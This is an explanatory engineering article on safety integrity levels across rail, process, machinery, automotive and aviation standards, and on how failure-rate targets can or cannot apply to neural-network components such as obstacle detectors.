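# Safety integrity levels and how integrity targets are assigned to learned components

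## Integrity levels, failure rates and learned components

A safety integrity level is a grade for how reliable a safety function must be, where a safety function is one meant to keep a hazard from causing harm. Industry and the railways use four grades. Carmakers and aircraft builders have their own scales, and on every scale the grade depends on the harm that the function's failure would cause. Engineers designed these scales for relays, valves, sensors and hand-written code. Many machines now also contain learned components, such as neural networks that detect people or obstacles in camera images, and engineers disagree about what a grade can mean for a part that errs a measurable fraction of the time.

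A driverless freight train needs a system that watches the track and brakes for obstacles such as a fallen tree or a stalled car. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analysed such a system for trains running at up to 120 km/h. They set out to limit how often it reports "no obstacle" when an obstacle is there, and adopted a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one such event in ten million hours. This ceiling belongs to SIL 3, the second-highest grade. They did not require the highest because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They took the figure from earlier risk studies because the European railway standards of the time had no official one for trains with this degree of automation.

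### Risk, and two kinds of failure

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity (STFC, *SC40 Glossary*). Tolerable risk is the amount that a society or its regulators accept. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic and programmable equipment, starts from hazards that exist before any electronics fail, such as a heavy train moving along an open line. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) explains that engineers estimate the risk with no safety function, compare it with the tolerable risk, and make the function good enough to reduce the risk to the tolerable level.

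A safety function can fall short of the required risk reduction in three ways. It can fail to operate when needed. It can work as designed and still be ineffective, as when a car drives onto a crossing fifty metres ahead of the train. It can also act at the wrong time and create a new risk. Fowler argues that rail and aviation practice focuses too much on the first and too little on how much risk a working function removes. He proposes a single target that covers all three. This matters for learned components because a detector that overlooks a dark object at dusk has not broken down in any ordinary sense, but the train still hits the object.

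A SIL applies to a function as a whole. A note in IEC 61508 says that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". Strictly speaking, a camera or neural network can be part of a SIL 3 function but can't itself be SIL 3, though people in the field often use the term more loosely.

Failures are either random or systematic. Random failures have physical causes such as wear. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large population of valves sticks at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can look up in component data. Systematic failures come from faults in the specification, design or code, and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011) lists particular combinations of inputs and environmental conditions among the triggers.

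The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, is the textbook case of systematic failure. Carrone (2016) recounts it in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*. Two identical guidance units ran identical software, one as a standby for the other. The software tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large to fit in 16 bits, and both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence. A standby would have saved the flight from a random failure, but this one had the same software fault as the main unit. Carrone points out that software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and adding up the failure rates of parts does not account for them. IEC 61508 therefore requires engineers to calculate a rate for random hardware failures and to follow prescribed development methods against systematic ones,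 with stricter methods at higher integrity levels.

### The SIL table and its two columns

A fire pump can be broken for months without hurting anyone until a fire starts, so its reliability is measured by the probability that it fails when needed, called the probability of failure on demand. The equipment that controls a set of railway points is in constant use, and any dangerous failure can lead directly to an accident, so it is measured by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand explain the distinction in these terms in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, and note that IEC 61508 sets the boundary at one demand a year. Functions demanded more often than that use the hourly measure, as continuous functions do.

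| Level | Rare demands: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The factor of 10,000 between the columns is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A function that receives one demand a year and fails on it with probability 10⁻⁴ allows 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, or about 10⁻⁸ an hour.

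A number cannot be moved directly from one column to the other, because the same hardware can fall in a different SIL band in each. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work through a pressure-relief function on a gas flare, using invented but realistic data. The sensor has 10⁻⁶ hidden dangerous failures an hour, the logic unit 10⁻⁷ and the valve 3 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. This hourly rate is in the SIL 1 band. A hidden failure lasts on average half the interval between tests, so the probability of failure on demand is about the rate times half the interval. If technicians test the function every 2,439 hours, roughly every hundred days, that probability is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. To work out how many accidents either number implies, one also has to know how often the pressure rises.

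Rates this small are easier to understand when converted to years. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the maximum for the freight train, a single function running continuously fails dangerously about once in 1,140 years. At 10⁻⁸, the upper edge of SIL 4, it fails about once in 11,400 years. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, equate SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which fits the strict edge of the band, 10⁻⁹. Failures are more frequent across a fleet. An operator with 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates five million hours a year and, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, should expect one dangerous failure every two years.

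Carrone thinks that nobody can show that a real system containing software meets such a number, and he reads the hourly figures as targets that determine how rigorous the development must be.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A, the lowest automotive safety integrity level, to ASIL D, the highest. It rates hazards that need only ordinary quality practice as QM ("quality management"), which is below ASIL A. Aviation's design assurance levels are lettered in the opposite order, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

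Engineers sometimes compare the SIL and ASIL scales, usually matching ASIL D with SIL 3, but the match is rough because the scales grade different things. A SIL specifies a range for how often a function may fail. An ASIL classifies a hazardous event, partly by controllability, the likelihood that the driver or someone else can still avert the harm. Controllability has no obvious counterpart for a freight train with nobody aboard. In addition, the hourly figures in ISO 26262 cover only random hardware failures.

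A design assurance level is a grade of development rigour and has no failure rate attached. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that in aviation the severity of a failure's effects determines the design assurance level and, separately, a cap on probability, such as 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor effect. Until now, only hardware has received a share of that cap, while software has had to show rigour instead. Aviation also measures exposure in hours of flight rather than hours in which a plant is switched on. Below, "integrity level" refers to all three, although the steps from a hazard to a particular level also differ by industry.

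### What a learned component is

A learned component is one whose behaviour an algorithm has fitted to data, rather than one whose rules a programmer has written. Pai describes its core as a mapping from inputs to outputs, built from training examples, and counts the hardware it runs on and any processing before and after it as part of the component. For the train, the input is a camera image and the output is "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels amount to a fallen tree. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) therefore treats the data as the component's specification, though an incomplete one, since no one can collect an example of every possible input.

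The error rate of such a component is the share of inputs it gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it turns up:

error rate = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x for which f(x) is wrong

The weights Pr(x) are the operational profile, the distribution of situations the component encounters in use. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so developers estimate the error rate on a test set of labelled examples held out of training. If a detector misses the obstacle in 200 of 10,000 test images that contain one, its estimated miss rate is 2%. This estimate applies in service only to the extent that the test images resemble the scenes the train will encounter. A single accuracy figure usually combines misses and false alarms, even though in obstacle detection misses are the dangerous errors and false alarms mostly cause delays.

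For a given input, a learned component's error is systematic, because a network that has stopped learning always returns the same answer to the same image. The National Academies cite a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. That is a design fault, like the one in Ariane's guidance software, and it recurs whenever a dog stands in snow. Over many inputs, however, the errors look random. The images arrive by chance, no one can list the bad ones beforehand, and an observer in the cab would see misses scattered irregularly at some average rate.

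That rate behaves differently from a valve's failure rate. Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles in clear air and 10% in fog. It misses 1.45% overall on a line where 5% of encounters happen in fog, and 3.7% on a line where 30% do, even though the network is the same. For this reason, *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a new class of failure, often triggered by distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data in operation.

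Ordinary software could also have an error rate in this sense, because a bug causes failures as often as its triggering inputs occur. In practice, though, a programmer who finds a bug removes it and hopes that none remain, whereas the developer of a neural network expects some errors to remain and has measured their rate. Pai concludes that this rate can go into a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to combine failure probabilities, alongside random hardware failures. He acknowledges that this departs from convention. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the idea on the grounds that measuring software by random-failure methods is technically infeasible and does nothing to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. Pai's probability is well defined, as the formula shows, but its value depends on an operational profile that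 no one fully knows, and this objection is harder to answer.

### Percentages against hourly targets

Developers of learned components report accuracy as a percentage. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, most of them engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, write that developers typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy in AI models and that this falls short of what the SIL bands require. They cite no measurements for this range. They also report that railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles on the track.

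Measured railway figures exist for maintenance. In *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance*, Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise developing faults in track circuits, the electrical loops that signalling systems use to locate trains. Across ten kinds of fault, nearly all of them produced in a laboratory, the classifier was right 99.3% of the time. The classifier does not perform a safety function, because it only advises the maintenance crew, and a track circuit that fails shows its section as occupied and stops the traffic.

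*Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) reports a still better result for the motors that move railway points, with 0.12% of faults missed on a test bench for one type of machine. That figure is a little hard to reconcile with the size of the test set. The bench data for that machine held 754 faulty movements, and the fifth set aside for testing is about 150, so a single miss would be 0.7%. In service, the network flagged 178 of 58,407 movements, and experts confirmed every one as a real anomaly. But nobody had labelled the other 58,229, and the paper gives no miss rate from service.

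The classifier's 99.3% accuracy means an error probability of 0.007 per decision. If it makes one safety-relevant decision an hour and every error is dangerous, its dangerous failure rate is 7 × 10⁻³ per hour. That is 700 times the limit for SIL 1, the most lenient hourly limit in the table, and 70,000 times the ceiling for the freight train. Read as a probability of failure on demand, 0.007 would fall in the SIL 2 band, but that column applies only to functions that meet at most one demand a year.

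Detection on the train itself performs about as badly. In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues judged from published reports that current image classifiers would not get below a 2% chance of misclassification, and they assumed that an obstacle or a badly degraded image turns up twice in 24 hours. A single detector with one attempt at each would then fail about 1.7 × 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 25 days. The target allows one failure in 1,140 years, so the shortfall is a factor of about 17,000, though detectors may have improved since. A real detector processes many images of each obstacle, which helps less the more its errors repeat from one image to the next.

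### Four views

Engineers have answered this mismatch in four main ways. Some hold that software integrity levels have only ever prescribed rigour in development, so a learned component needs suitable development methods rather than a failure rate. A second group, which includes Pai, counts the component's errors alongside hardware failures in the failure budget, the total dangerous failure rate allowed for the function. A third group would give the learned component little or no integrity rating and rely on conventional monitors and independent channels around it to meet the required level. A fourth group sets the target for the whole vehicle and compares the harm it does with that done by a human driver. European railway rules already permit such a comparison for driverless trains, but Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*,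 found few published measurements of how well train drivers detect obstacles.

The views differ on a few questions, most of them partly empirical. They include how to rate a hazard when no driver is ready to step in, how much failure-free testing a target requires, and how to convert an error rate per image into a failure rate per hour. The views also differ on whether two redundant channels fail independently, whether test results still hold when the surroundings change, and how much credit a system can get for a good service record.

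## How an integrity level is derived from a hazard

Engineers usually derive an integrity level before anyone designs the function that must meet it. The method varies by industry. Process engineers calculate the level from frequencies, machine builders use a graph or a score sheet, carmakers combine three ratings, and aircraft builders base it on the worst effect a failure could have.

### Calculating with frequencies

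The IEC technical report *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) sets out the arithmetic behind the simpler tools. Assessors describe who gets hurt in an accident, how badly, and what starts it. They estimate how often the starting event happens and multiply by the probabilities that it goes on to hurt someone, such as the chance that a person is nearby and cannot get away. The product is the accident rate without the safety function. Dividing the tolerable rate for harm of that severity by this product gives the maximum allowed probability that the function fails.

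Take a pressurised vessel in a chemical plant, with invented figures. Its pressure controller fails about once in ten years, and the vessel then bursts unless something intervenes. Someone is close enough to be killed 10% of the time. Without safeguards, the vessel kills someone 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. The company tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year from this hazard. It plans a shutdown function that closes the feed valve when the pressure gets too high, and this function has to make deaths 2,000 times rarer:

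allowed probability of failure on demand = 5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This failure probability is in the SIL 3 band. The level depends directly on the tolerable frequency, which is a policy decision. A company that tolerated 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year could accept a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2.

The example so far assumes that the vessel has no other protection. Layer-of-protection analysis, a common refinement in the process industries, credits the other safeguards first and assigns only the remaining risk to the safety function. A safeguard counts if it could prevent the accident by itself and shares no parts with the starting event or the other credited safeguards. Suppose the vessel has a mechanical relief valve that sticks one time in 100, and an alarm to which the operator responds correctly nine times in ten.

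| Safeguards credited | Deaths a year without the shutdown function | Allowed probability of failure on demand | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Relief valve | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |
| Relief valve and alarm | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | None |

With both safeguards in place, the shutdown function only has to halve the risk, so no SIL applies. But if the alarm uses the same pressure sensor as the controller, a single sensor fault can both cause the accident and keep the alarm from sounding. The alarm then doesn't count as risk reduction, and the shutdown function must again meet SIL 1.

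For a function in constant use, the calculation leaves out the frequency of starting events because the function's own failure starts the accident. For example, a controller keeps a robot arm slow around people. Someone is within reach 10% of the time and would fail to dodge a fast arm half the time, so one dangerous failure in twenty injures somebody. If the tolerable limit is 10⁻⁵ serious injuries a year, the controller may fail dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which corresponds to SIL 3.

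### Risk graphs and score sheets

The designer of a new machine rarely has such definite frequencies. A risk graph uses a few broad categories instead. The graph in the machinery standard ISO 13849 branches on severity (S1 for slight injuries, S2 for serious ones), exposure (F1 for rare or brief, F2 for frequent or long), and avoidance (P1 if a person could escape under certain conditions, P2 if escape is hardly possible). Each path ends at a required performance level, from PL a (lowest) to PL e (highest). Performance levels are used for machinery alongside SILs. PL d covers the same hourly failure rates as SIL 2, and PL e the same as SIL 3.

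*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a circular saw whose blade turns behind a door. A sensor must cut the power when the operator opens the door. The blade could kill, so the severity is S2. The operator has to open the door from time to time to remove metal shavings, which gives F2. The blade is clearly visible and there is room to get away, which gives P1. Together, these ratings lead to PL d. The result would be PL c if the operator opened the door only rarely, or PL e if the operator opened it as often as now but had no room to step back.

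IEC 61508 has a risk graph with a fourth branch for the demand rate, meaning how often the dangerous situation would arise without the function. A lower demand rate moves the result down. The score sheet in IEC 62061, another machinery standard, covers similar ground and ends at a SIL. The assessor scores the frequency of exposure, the probability of the dangerous event and the difficulty of avoiding it, adds the three scores, and looks up the total against the severity:

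| Worst injury | Total 3–4 | 5–7 | 8–10 | 11–13 | 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, loss of an eye or arm | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| Broken limb, loss of a finger | – | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Injury needing a doctor | – | – | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| Injury needing first aid | – | – | – | Other measures | SIL 1 |

Lundteigen scores the saw 4 for exposure at least once a fortnight, 3 for a "possible" event and 3 for harm that people "rarely" avoid. The total is 10, which gives SIL 2 when the worst injury is death or a lost arm. That is the highest total that gives SIL 2 at this severity. An assessor who called the event "likely" would score it 4, raising the total to 11 and the requirement to SIL 3, which lowers the limit on dangerous failures from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. A total of 9 would still give SIL 2. With the original total of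 10, an assessor who expected a lost finger at worst would arrive at SIL 1.

Lundteigen notes that SIL 2 agrees with the PL d from the risk graph, but the agreement depends on how avoidance is rated. In the graph she assumes the operator can get away from the blade, while on the score sheet she rates avoidance as "rarely" possible. These ratings don't flatly contradict each other, because the two standards word their categories differently. But someone who took "rarely" to mean the graph's "scarcely possible" would get PL e, one level above the SIL 2 from the score sheet.

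Both tools have numbers behind their categories, and choosing those numbers is called calibration. In the method IEC describes, the toolmaker takes logarithms of the probabilities, so that multiplying them becomes adding, then divides each scale into classes and gives each class a score. If F2 represents ten times as much exposure as F1, choosing F2 should require a function that fails a tenth as often. The totals at which the SIL changes therefore imply a tolerable accident rate, even if the standard never states one. The classes also introduce rounding. If the boundary between F1 and F2 is at 10% of working time, exposures of 9% and 11% lead to different levels although the risk is nearly the same.

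Industries calibrate their risk graphs differently. *From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) compares several standards and finds that the graph for earth-moving machinery, which has one more severity class, gives results one step lower than the graph in ISO 13849. A hazard that requires PL d in a factory may therefore require only PL c on an excavator. The paper concludes that a method must at least be calibrated to the risk level of the industry that uses it.

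### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262 has carmakers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, give the definitions: less than once a year for most drivers at E1, a few times a year at E2, once a month or more at E3, and almost every drive at E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that. A zero on any of the scales gives QM. The other combinations give these levels:

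| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Addition works here, as on the machinery score sheet, because neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability are roughly a factor of ten apart. The assessor assumes that the malfunction happens and rates what follows, so its probability is not an input.

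Suppose a car with a human driver has an automatic emergency brake that relies on a camera and a neural network. In one of the two kinds of error the network can make, it detects an obstacle that isn't there, and the car brakes hard on a motorway with another car close behind. The crash could kill (S3), a commuter is in this situation on almost every drive (E4), and the driver behind has very little time to react (C3). These illustrative ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. A team that expected nine in ten following drivers to stop in time would choose C2 and get ASIL C.

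The network can also miss a stopped car, leaving the emergency brake inactive. This crash could kill too (S3), but a driver needs an emergency stop perhaps a few times a year (E2), and an attentive driver is already braking (C1). The sum is 6, which gives QM, so misses create no safety requirement here. That holds only as long as someone is driving, and misses were the dangerous errors for the driverless freight train. Because the same network makes both errors, it inherits the stricter rating unless the designers split the requirement between it and a second element, which is called decomposition.

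An ASIL also sets a target rate for random hardware failures that could violate the safety requirement. The limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL C. ISO 26262 recommends 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B as well, and sets no figure for ASIL A. These limits do not cover errors a network makes while its hardware is working properly, such as braking for a shadow.

### Failure conditions in aviation

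In August 2024, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, replaced its main guidance on the subject with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which sorts failure conditions by their effect on the aircraft, the people aboard and the crew. It uses the same terms as EASA, the European regulator, including a separate "hazardous" class that the earlier American guidance lacked. The development levels in the last column come from an industry guideline whose current edition is SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023).

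| Failure condition | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few people badly hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ | B |
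| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The limits are orders of magnitude. For the two strictest classes, the FAA can accept a calculated value up to three times the limit.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking a total over every possible failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record, but it does not treat meeting the number as sufficient. No single failure, however improbable,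 may cause a catastrophe, and a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Suppose a camera system with a neural network finds the runway and guides the aircraft down to it. If the system switches itself off with a clear warning at a safe height, the crew breaks off the approach and tries again. Assessors might call that failure minor, with a probability limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the system guides the aircraft towards the wrong spot in low cloud without warning, the result could be catastrophic. The worst case determines the development level, which is A. The limit for the wrong guidance is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, averaged over a typical flight. With one landing per flight and an average flight of 2.5 hours, the system may mislead the crew on at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ of landings, or one in 400 million. The aircraft maker proposes a level for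 each function and each item that carries it out, and the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011) calls for a justification in the certification plan.

The car industry's ISO 26262 grades controllability by the share of people who would cope, whereas the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. In aviation, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly if the crew can recognise the problem and the response does not overload them. Otherwise, the designers have to change the task or the system. The probability calculation can still include exposure to outside conditions. For example, if a failure matters only in a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing, analysts may use a standard probability of 10⁻² per flight for that crosswind.

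### Disagreement between analysts

Every method except the aviation one multiplies or adds several judgements, so modest disagreements can accumulate. If one automotive team chooses S3, E4 and C3 and another chooses S2, E3 and C2, they differ by only one class on each scale but arrive at ASIL D and ASIL A, the highest and lowest levels. The aviation method relies on fewer judgements, but each has a larger effect. Classifying a failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic raises its allowed probability a hundredfold.

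In a study for the Finnish research centre VTT, Malm and colleagues had 19 assessors rate nine hazards of mobile work machines and 17 assessors rate nine hazards of a robot cell, which produced 299 risk estimates made with both ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. They observe that analysts with different backgrounds typically reach different results, and they consider it arguable whether either method gave the right answers. There was no independent measurement of the true risk, so even close agreement between assessors would only have shown that they shared the same assumptions.

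Khastgir and colleagues attribute the variation in automotive hazard ratings partly to ISO 26262 itself, which offers sample tables but no method for arriving at a rating. Experts therefore rely on their own experience, and the same expert may rate a hazard differently on another day. Khastgir and colleagues wrote explicit rules for severity and controllability and tested them in a workshop with functional safety specialists from several countries. Ratings varied less with the rules, but they still differed wherever a rule was open to interpretation. A second, independent team could expose the first team's assumptions, but Khastgir and colleagues think carmakers lack the time and staff for that.

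Cost also influences the ratings, because a higher ASIL requires more rigorous development. For example, ISO 26262 recommends deliberately injecting faults in software unit tests at levels A to C and highly recommends it at level D. Khastgir and colleagues write that this cost always pushes the industry towards lower ASILs. Errors at this stage are hard to correct later, because engineers build and test the function against the wrong requirement. Malm and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 40% of the faults behind incidents with programmable electronic systems arose while people were specifying the safety requirements.

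### The technology as a black box

None of these methods takes the technology as an input. An assessor can rate the shutdown function, the saw's door sensor, the emergency brake and the runway finder without knowing whether relays, hand-written code or a neural network will implement them. The FAA ties the rigour of development to how severely the aircraft would be affected if the system malfunctioned or stopped working. It considers the technology later, when deciding how much analysis to ask for, and asks for less if the system is simple and conventional.

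A learned component therefore gets neither a lower level for being hard to verify nor a stricter one for being new. If unwanted braking is an ASIL D hazard, it is ASIL D whether the system uses a radar with a fixed threshold or a camera with a neural network. The carmaker can't argue for ASIL B on the grounds that no network is accurate enough for D. Neither the risk graph nor the score sheet takes the type of technology into account, although legislation sometimes does. Lundteigen reports that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, includes rules on the safe use of AI.

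The choice of technology can still change the list of hazards. For example, braking for a shadow becomes a hazard only once the designers add an automatic brake. IEC's procedure also assumes that the function will prevent the harm "if it works as devised", so it counts only the accidents in which the function fails. This is reasonable for the shutdown valve, since a closed valve stops the flow. But a detector can miss an obstacle without having broken down, and the derivation does not settle whether such a miss counts as a failure.

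## The view that a software level prescribes rigour and claims no failure rate

Some engineers think that software has no failure rate, so whether a detector's miss counts as a failure matters less to them. All software faults are systematic, so a program without faults never fails. On this view, a level sets how thoroughly developers should specify, review and test a program, and does not predict how often it will fail. Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this position at length in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They would give a program a reliability of either 1 or 0, and they accept that this rarely satisfies a hardware engineer who needs a number for a calculation.

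### Levels as lists of methods

In aviation, the methods come from DO-178C, the software guideline that the FAA and EASA accept. It sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. At higher levels, someone other than the developer has to check more of the work, and the tests have to be more thorough.

Suppose a line of code sounds a horn if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C the tests must execute every statement, so one test with both conditions true is enough. At level B they must also make the decision come out both true and false, which takes a second test with the horn silent. At level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. None of these tests yields a failure rate per hour. DO-178C includes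 a warning, which Daniels and Tudor quote, that development to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, consists largely of tables with a row for each method and a column for each ASIL. Each entry shows whether the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL, recommends it, or makes no recommendation for or against it. The standard recommends the three-test criterion for the horn at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. The hourly limits that go with an ASIL are in the part on hardware.

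IEC 61508 grades components separately, on a scale from 1 to 4 called systematic capability. The grade measures confidence that a component's systematic faults are controlled well enough for a given SIL, provided that engineers follow the component's safety manual. A network, which can't itself be SIL 3, could in principle have a systematic capability of 3. But the standard departs from the rigour-only view in places. Daniels and Tudor point out that it also recommends statistical testing of software, and that an annex lists how many failure-free hours would support each SIL.

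### Daniels and Tudor and their critics

Statistical testing usually treats a program as a Bernoulli process, in which each run either succeeds or fails and the chance of failure is the same every time. Daniels and Tudor accept that each run succeeds or fails, but reject the assumption that the chance of failure is constant. A program that adds one to a counter on every run, where the counter overflows after 65,535, will work 65,535 times in a row and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February and starts on 1 March 2016 will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. In both cases, the long record without failures gives an engineer confidence just before the program fails.

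The paper drew two published replies. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, objects that the examples don't meet the conditions for using the model, so they can't count against it. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because the tester should have sampled from all the dates on which the program will run. The arithmetic supports them, since a tester who draws 5,000 dates at random from the four-year cycle has about a 97% chance of including a 29 February. But the tester must first realise that the date matters, and Daniels and Tudor's better point is that nobody can easily list everything a program depends on in its surroundings.

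Littlewood and Strigini also give a counterexample to the general rejection of failure probabilities for software. The software in the main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Demands on such a system can be a year apart, so one has little influence on the next. Both sides agree that statistical testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before an aircraft enters service.

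Daniels and Tudor rest their case for DO-178C largely on its record. With some 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience, they know of no aircraft lost in passenger service because software developed to the guideline failed to implement its requirements. If each jet flies a plausible 3,000 hours a year, the fleet logs about 80 million hours annually, and a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur about once in twelve years. The record is impressive, but Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument, and Daniels and Tudor reject the use of statistics for software. To complete the argument, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems did achieve 10⁻⁹ and that following the guideline was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next aircraft type will achieve it too. Littlewood and Strigini expect that the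 guideline alone would still leave too high a chance of catastrophe over the life of an aircraft type, though evidence from testing and operation could lower it.

The record also covers only part of the work. In several accidents, the software did exactly what its requirements specified. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the requirements specified that both main landing-gear legs had to carry weight first. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the main weakness, and they recommend formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check requirements and code. Their evidence includes a trial on automotive software with 48 planted errors. Ordinary human review, an established tool and a proof-based tool from Tudor's company all found the 48. The proof-based tool also found one that nobody had planted and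 took 60 to 80% less time, so the trial is stronger evidence that the tool saves time than that it improves reliability.

DO-178C controls the translation of written requirements into code, and this thirty-year record is evidence that developers do that translation correctly. A neural network's weights do not come from written requirements, so the record is only weak evidence of how well an algorithm learns from examples.

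The counter example applies less well to a neural network than to ordinary code. Daniels and Tudor concede that a constant failure probability might be a fair assumption for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs, and a network that examines one image at a time keeps no such memory either. The leap-year example still applies, since a detector trained on summer images may start to fail when it first snows.

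### Good practice as evidence of perfection

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) consider recommending stricter methods for more critical software a reasonable way to get good software, but they criticise the lack of agreement about what it shows. They find it "astonishing" that people who rely on IEC 61508 still can't agree on what they may claim about a system when its developers have used the methods for a particular SIL. One assessor might assign the program the failure rate of its SIL band, while another might assume it never fails. There is also little hard evidence that the methods work. For example, nobody systematically collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" of a program turns out to be false.

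Littlewood and Strigini propose a different reading. Reviews, tests and proofs aim to find faults and remove them, or to show that none are there. Success at this is evidence that the program has no faults, and only indirectly evidence about how often it fails. An assessor should therefore ask how probable it is that the program is perfect:

probability of failure on a demand = (1 − p) × q

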